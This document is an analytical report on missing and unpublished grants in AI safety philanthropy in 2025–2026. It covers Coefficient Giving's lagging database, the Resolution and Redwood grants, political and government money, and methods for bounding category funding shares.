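The highest estimate of the gap comes from a reader's comment on Rubens's *Historical EA funding data* (2025). The reader wrote in late 2025 that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing "as much as half" of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, which included biosecurity as well as AI. The reader inferred this upper limit from another online discussion. If every grant had been published three months late, the database would have been missing less than a third of the grants made so far that year, so a gap of half would require longer delays or unusually large grants in the autumn. Open Philanthropy recommended at least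 one such grant that September, $28.7 million to FAR.AI.

Most of that gap has probably closed. By October 2026, Coefficient Giving had listed $409.3 million for 2025 from its two main funds for AI work. If half were still missing, the true figure would be about $819 million, or $884 million including its $65 million for biosecurity. It directed just over $1 billion across all causes that year, according to its chief executive's letter, so very little would be left for global health and farm animal welfare. The estimate is therefore better evidence that grants are posted late than that they are never posted.

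Rubens scaled up the figures for incomplete years, which is reasonable for totals but can't correct shares. If a funder has listed $60 million in technical grants and $40 million in governance grants, doubling both leaves the technical share at 60%, which is right only if the missing grants have the same mix as the listed ones.

Other funders are also behind in publishing their 2026 grants. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators recommend grants to several donors at once, expects its first round to total about $45 million. It appears to have told grantees the results, but Manifund found no published list on 1 November. The Transformative AI Fund had posted no grants nearly three months after its launch. Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation that gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025, had named no recipients from its three 2026 AI safety calls, although decisions on two were due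 in the summer.

### Resolution and Redwood Research

The largest known unpublished grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that plans to use AI to speed up alignment theory and rigorous experiments. This is slightly more than the $157 million Coefficient Giving gave to all technical safety work in 2025.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with the other $52 million depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The OECD defines a commitment as a firm obligation, so by that definition only the $108 million counts now. Coefficient Giving uses the full $160 million when it calls this its largest AI safety grant. An analyst should calculate shares with both amounts.

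The base also includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on alignment research elsewhere and on shared infrastructure. The size of this budget is undisclosed, so analysts can't yet subtract it from the original award.

Resolution announced the grant in July 2026, but it was still missing from Coefficient Giving's database on 1 November, so the funder can't have been waiting for the grantee's announcement, as it sometimes does. The entry might be missing because of the payment schedule, since some of the money is conditional and the funder prefers to publicise grants after paying them.

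The database also lacks a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. Coefficient Giving published that figure on 9 September 2026. It seems to conflict with *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), which said five days earlier that Redwood "runs on a $36m grant".

The $36 million is probably one year of the two-year grant, since doubling it gives $72 million, but it could be an earlier grant. Either way, "more than $70 million" is the better figure for the 2026 commitment, because it comes from the funder and covers the whole term. Adding the two figures could count a year of funding twice.

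The $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute is missing too. The three grants total at least $240 million, almost exactly what the funder's AI fund had listed for 2026 by mid-October.

### One month against the whole list

By mid-October, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 75 grants for 2026, worth $240.6 million. Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August alone. Even if every listed grant dated from August, at least $111 million would be missing from the list. Adding the $46.3 million listed by the GCR Opportunities Fund brings the total to $286.9 million, still $65 million short of the August commitment.

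The real gap must be larger, because some of the listed grants surely date from other months. The lists also include governance grants, which the August figure probably leaves out. If the funder committed the Resolution money by July, when the grant became public, its commitments by the end of August came to at least $512 million, of which at least $225 million is missing.

A three-month posting lag could explain the missing money without Coefficient Giving hiding it. With that lag, a list checked in mid-October would be missing everything after mid-July, including all of August. But the funder is now making decisions much faster. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, and Tsimerman's took 12 days. If the funder commits money faster but posts entries at the same speed, a larger share of each year's money will be missing at any given time.

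The list also grows slowly. In the two weeks to 15 October, the AI fund's count for 2026 stayed at 75, while the GCR Opportunities Fund added one grant and $1.2 million. The 75 listed grants average $3.2 million, compared with $1.7 million for the 189 grants listed for 2025. Posting one or two of the largest missing grants could therefore change the shares more than posting dozens of typical ones.

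### Spending that isn't listed as an AI grant

Coefficient Giving's policies differ slightly on how much it publishes. Its guidance to grantees says it adds basic information about all grants "by default", while its privacy policy says only that it publishes "many grants", with exceptions for safety. Neither document gives the number or value of withheld grants. The database policy says the organization may also publish information about contracts, so contracted work might not appear even if a similar grant would.

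For-profit investments could become a larger gap. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures by default donate their shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to ensure that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in companies affected by the policies it supports. According to the foundation, Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

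Suppose a funder invests $20 million in a company that builds tools to monitor AI agents, then gives its shares in the company to a malaria charity. The investment paid for AI safety work, but the only entry in the grants database may be a donation to fight malaria. An analyst who filters the database by cause would miss the AI safety investment. The value recorded for the shares could also differ from the $20 million invested.

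The funder still works mainly through grants, and it hasn't published a breakdown of its investments by cause. If that breakdown becomes available, analysts should report the investments separately from the grants. They shouldn't also add the donated shares to the AI total, because that would count both the purchase of the shares and their later donation.

### Political money

Money for campaigns and lobbying is even less likely to appear in a grants database. American charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Donors who want to do more can give to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups or to super-PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Super-PACs report their donors to the election regulator, but 501(c)(4) groups generally don't have to name theirs publicly.

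Foundations also use separate legal entities for this work. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a profile based on tax filings, lists grants to advocacy groups including Californians Against Pandemics, Open New York and IFP Action. The median grant is $200,000. These groups work on several causes, so the profile doesn't show how much went to AI, but some of the funder's grants may be recorded outside its main database.

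Leicht describes how this money can influence AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the super-PAC network Public First, ran ads against Representative Lori Trahan after she and Representative Jay Obernolte proposed a federal AI law. The draft would have strengthened some safety rules but overridden many state laws. Under the codebook, a campaign about such a law counts as governance work, although Leicht complains that the ads didn't mention the bill's safety merits.

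Some political spending doesn't belong in an AI safety count, because donors may choose a candidate based on many issues and AI companies may spend to serve their commercial interests. The best approach is to count advocacy on AI safety laws as governance if its purpose is clear, and to report election spending on a separate line.

Leaving out advocacy makes governance's share of funding look too small and can hide a rise in that share. In the invented example below, governance's true share grows from 30% to 40%, and the public record always includes 95% of the money for everything else.

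| Governance money in the public record | Recorded share, earlier year | Recorded share, later year | Recorded rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in both years | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 70% in both years | 24% | 33% | 9 points |
| 95% in the earlier year, 70% in the later year | 30% | 33% | 3 points |

The gap between published and total grantmaking is probably growing, and a growing gap hides most of the trend, whereas a constant one would barely affect it. Leicht expects employees of AI companies to spend heavily on politics after their companies go public, and few of them are likely to publish lists of grants. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Even a tiny part of that would be large compared with current AI governance funding.

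### Funders without full lists

For some large funders, the public record contains little more than a total. The table uses Manifund's figures, in millions of dollars. Most of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Public detail on AI grants | Stated focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview | 60 | 200 | Number of organisations supported by one fund | Several areas, including a private fund for digital minds |
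| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No list | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, young people |
| Astralis | Not published | 100 | A few named grantees | Governance, international cooperation, building expertise |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About 15 | 40 | Grants made through Manifund | Urgent gaps in funding |

Longview's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, but Longview doesn't publish an amount for the fund. The $200 million figure for 2026 comes from a hiring page that Longview has since removed. Longview now says only that it expects 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

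The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could affect the shares most. In June 2026, it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". It hadn't published a list by November, so Manifund's figure of $250 million for the year is an estimate. Two of the programme's four priorities, defence against biological and cyber threats, would count as security under the codebook if the threats involved AI. The foundation is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects, some of which could count as structural risk.

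The foundation's apparent size also depends on whether an analyst counts its grant agreements or its payments. By late September, it had approved more than $750 million in agreements across all its programmes but paid out only about $200 million, so counting payments would make it look about a quarter as large.

Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors. In August 2026, it said it had "mobilised" more than $60 million that year, though that could include money raised but not yet granted. It has named a few grantees, including the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. Given its stated focus, the missing grants would probably add more to governance and field-building than to technical research.

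The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, but Manifund's Trace database itemises only 9% of the fund's estimated giving. The fund's grants through Manifund's platform came to $1.75 million in 2025 and $2.77 million in 2026 up to 1 November. Its total giving for 2026 is estimated at $25 million in Trace and $40 million in Manifund's bulletin, which bases its figure on private communications.

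By these estimates, the four funders will give about $590 million in 2026, compared with at least $75 million in 2025. Macroscopic, which also publishes little about its grants, could add as much as $100 million. Even if Coefficient Giving posted every grant on time, the public record would cover a smaller share of the field's funding than it did in 2025.

### Government and company programmes

Government and company money is hard to attribute to particular funders. One example is the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund of more than £27 million (roughly $35 million) for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences, but how much each backer gave is not public.

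If the question is how much money is available for each kind of work, the project clearly belongs in the total, because a researcher can do the same alignment work with a government grant as with a charitable one. The four funders compared at the start gave roughly $505 million in 2025. If 45% of that went to technical research, adding the project's $35 million would raise technical research's share to about 49%.

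But the broadening claim is mainly about what AI safety's philanthropic funders chose to support. The British government's decision to fund alignment research isn't evidence that Coefficient Giving or SFF preferred it. Philanthropic funders might reduce their technical grants because a government programme now covers that work, and adding the programme to their total would hide that change.

Government and company programmes should therefore stay out of the headline share and appear in a second total for the whole field. The philanthropic contributions to the Alignment Project belong in the headline share, but nobody can add them until the backers publish the amounts. An analyst who includes the full £27 million also has to avoid counting any of it again in the totals for the tactical fund and Schmidt Sciences.

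The same problem arises with a call for research on the safety of many interacting AI agents, worth up to $10 million. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's research agency ARIA. Some of that research would count as structural risk under the codebook. That category is small, so the call could increase it substantially, though only part of the money is philanthropic.

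Whether the extra money is recent also matters. Funding from the US National Science Foundation and OpenAI made up 18% of McAleese's total for 2024. AI Forge is a new US government programme for research on interpretability, control and robustness. Adding it to a 2026 total would make technical research appear to grow compared with any year that left out government grants. The second total therefore needs the same rules for which grants to include in every year.

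Gifts in kind, such as Nvidia's computing time for British research, are harder to compare because their stated value may be higher than what they cost the donor. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million for safety research, but that figure includes the time of experts from its own platform.

### Bounds on a share

Even if an analyst knows nothing about the missing grants except their total, it is possible to calculate the lowest and highest share a category could have. Let T be the total listed, K the listed money in the category and U the unseen money. The share is lowest if none of the unseen money went to the category and highest if all of it did:

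lowest share = K / (T + U)

highest share = (K + U) / (T + U)

Suppose a funder lists $100 million in grants, including $30 million for governance, and leaves another $25 million unpublished. Governance's true share is between 24% (30/125) and 44% (55/125). For any category, the gap between the two bounds equals the unpublished share of all the money, here 25/125, or 20 percentage points. To narrow a share to a range of 10 percentage points without assumptions about the unpublished grants, an analyst therefore has to see at least 90% of the money.

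This test is hard to meet for the whole field. By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient Giving and SFF gave $444 million in 2025, while Longview, Macroscopic and the tactical fund gave $105 million. If those last three listed no individual grants, the range would be 19 percentage points wide. For 2026, with the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis included, the two funders that publish lists are expected to give $1,064 million and the others $690 million. The range would then be 39 points wide, even if Coefficient Giving and SFF published all their grants on time.

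Comparing two years widens the range further. If 19% of the money is unseen in one year and 39% in the next, the change in a category's share could lie anywhere within a range of 58 points. In the worst case, the unseen grants would cancel or reverse a measured shift of 10 or 15 points. That case is very unlikely, because it requires all the unseen money to go to the category in one year and none of it in the other.

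Assumptions about the unseen grants can narrow the range. If the fraction of unseen money that went to the category is between a and b, the bounds become:

(K + aU) / (T + U) and (K + bU) / (T + U)

In the governance example, assuming that between a fifth and a half of the unseen $25 million went to governance narrows the range for its share from 24–44% to 28–34%. The assumption needs a reason, such as the funder's stated focus. Narrowing the range is especially important for AI welfare. If AI welfare received $1 million of the listed $100 million, its worst-case bounds would be 0.8% and 20.8%, but the upper figure isn't credible without evidence that funders are making large private grants for it.

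### The technical share in 2026

A single missing entry, such as the Resolution grant, can change the result considerably. Coefficient Giving's two funds list $286.9 million for 2026. If half of that, $143.5 million, were technical, adding Resolution's $160 million would raise the technical share from 50% to 68% ($303.5 million of $446.9 million). Counting only the guaranteed $108 million would raise it to 64%.

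Nobody has published a classification of the listed grants, so the 50% starting point is an assumption, and the table varies it. The last column also adds $70 million for Redwood, which is technical, and $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, which counts as field-building.

| Technical share of listed grants | With Resolution's base only | With all of Resolution's grant | With all three missing grants |
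|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| 30% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| 40% | 56% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| 60% | 71% | 74% | 76% |
| 70% | 78% | 81% | 82% |

Half may be too high a starting point for the technical share. In 2025, the funder's $157 million for technical safety was 38% of what the same two funds list for that year, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same work. Starting from 38%, adding all three missing grants raises the technical share to 64%. Even if none of the listed grants were technical, the Resolution and Redwood grants alone would bring the share to 44%.

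Adding the missing grants also lowers every other category's share, even though the funding for those categories stays the same. If governance received 25% of the listed money, or about $72 million, adding the three grants would reduce its share to 14%. Governance would need another $80 million in unrecorded funding to return to 25%.

If the funder's expected $1 billion is the full-year total, about $473 million remains beyond the listed grants and the three missing ones. Some of it was probably committed in August, and some may not have been committed yet. If we assume half of the listed grants are technical, the full-year technical share could be anywhere from 37% to 85%.

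According to the funder's own totals for technical safety, security and field-building, the technical share was 45% in 2025. For the share to stay at that level, only 16% of the remaining $473 million would have to be technical, or 23% if 38% of the listed grants are technical. These thresholds are approximate because the $1 billion probably excludes governance, while the lists include it. Still, the technical share would fall below its 2025 level only if the remaining grants were much less technical than the known ones.

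The answer is less certain for the field as a whole. Listed and known missing grants total $526.9 million, and Manifund expects another $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Assuming again that half of the listed grants are technical, adding the foundation's money would lower the technical share from 71% to 48% if it all went to biological and cyber defence, or raise it to 80% if it all went to technical research. The foundation's stated priorities make a result between those extremes much more likely, but nobody outside the foundation can say how close it would be to either without a list of its grants.
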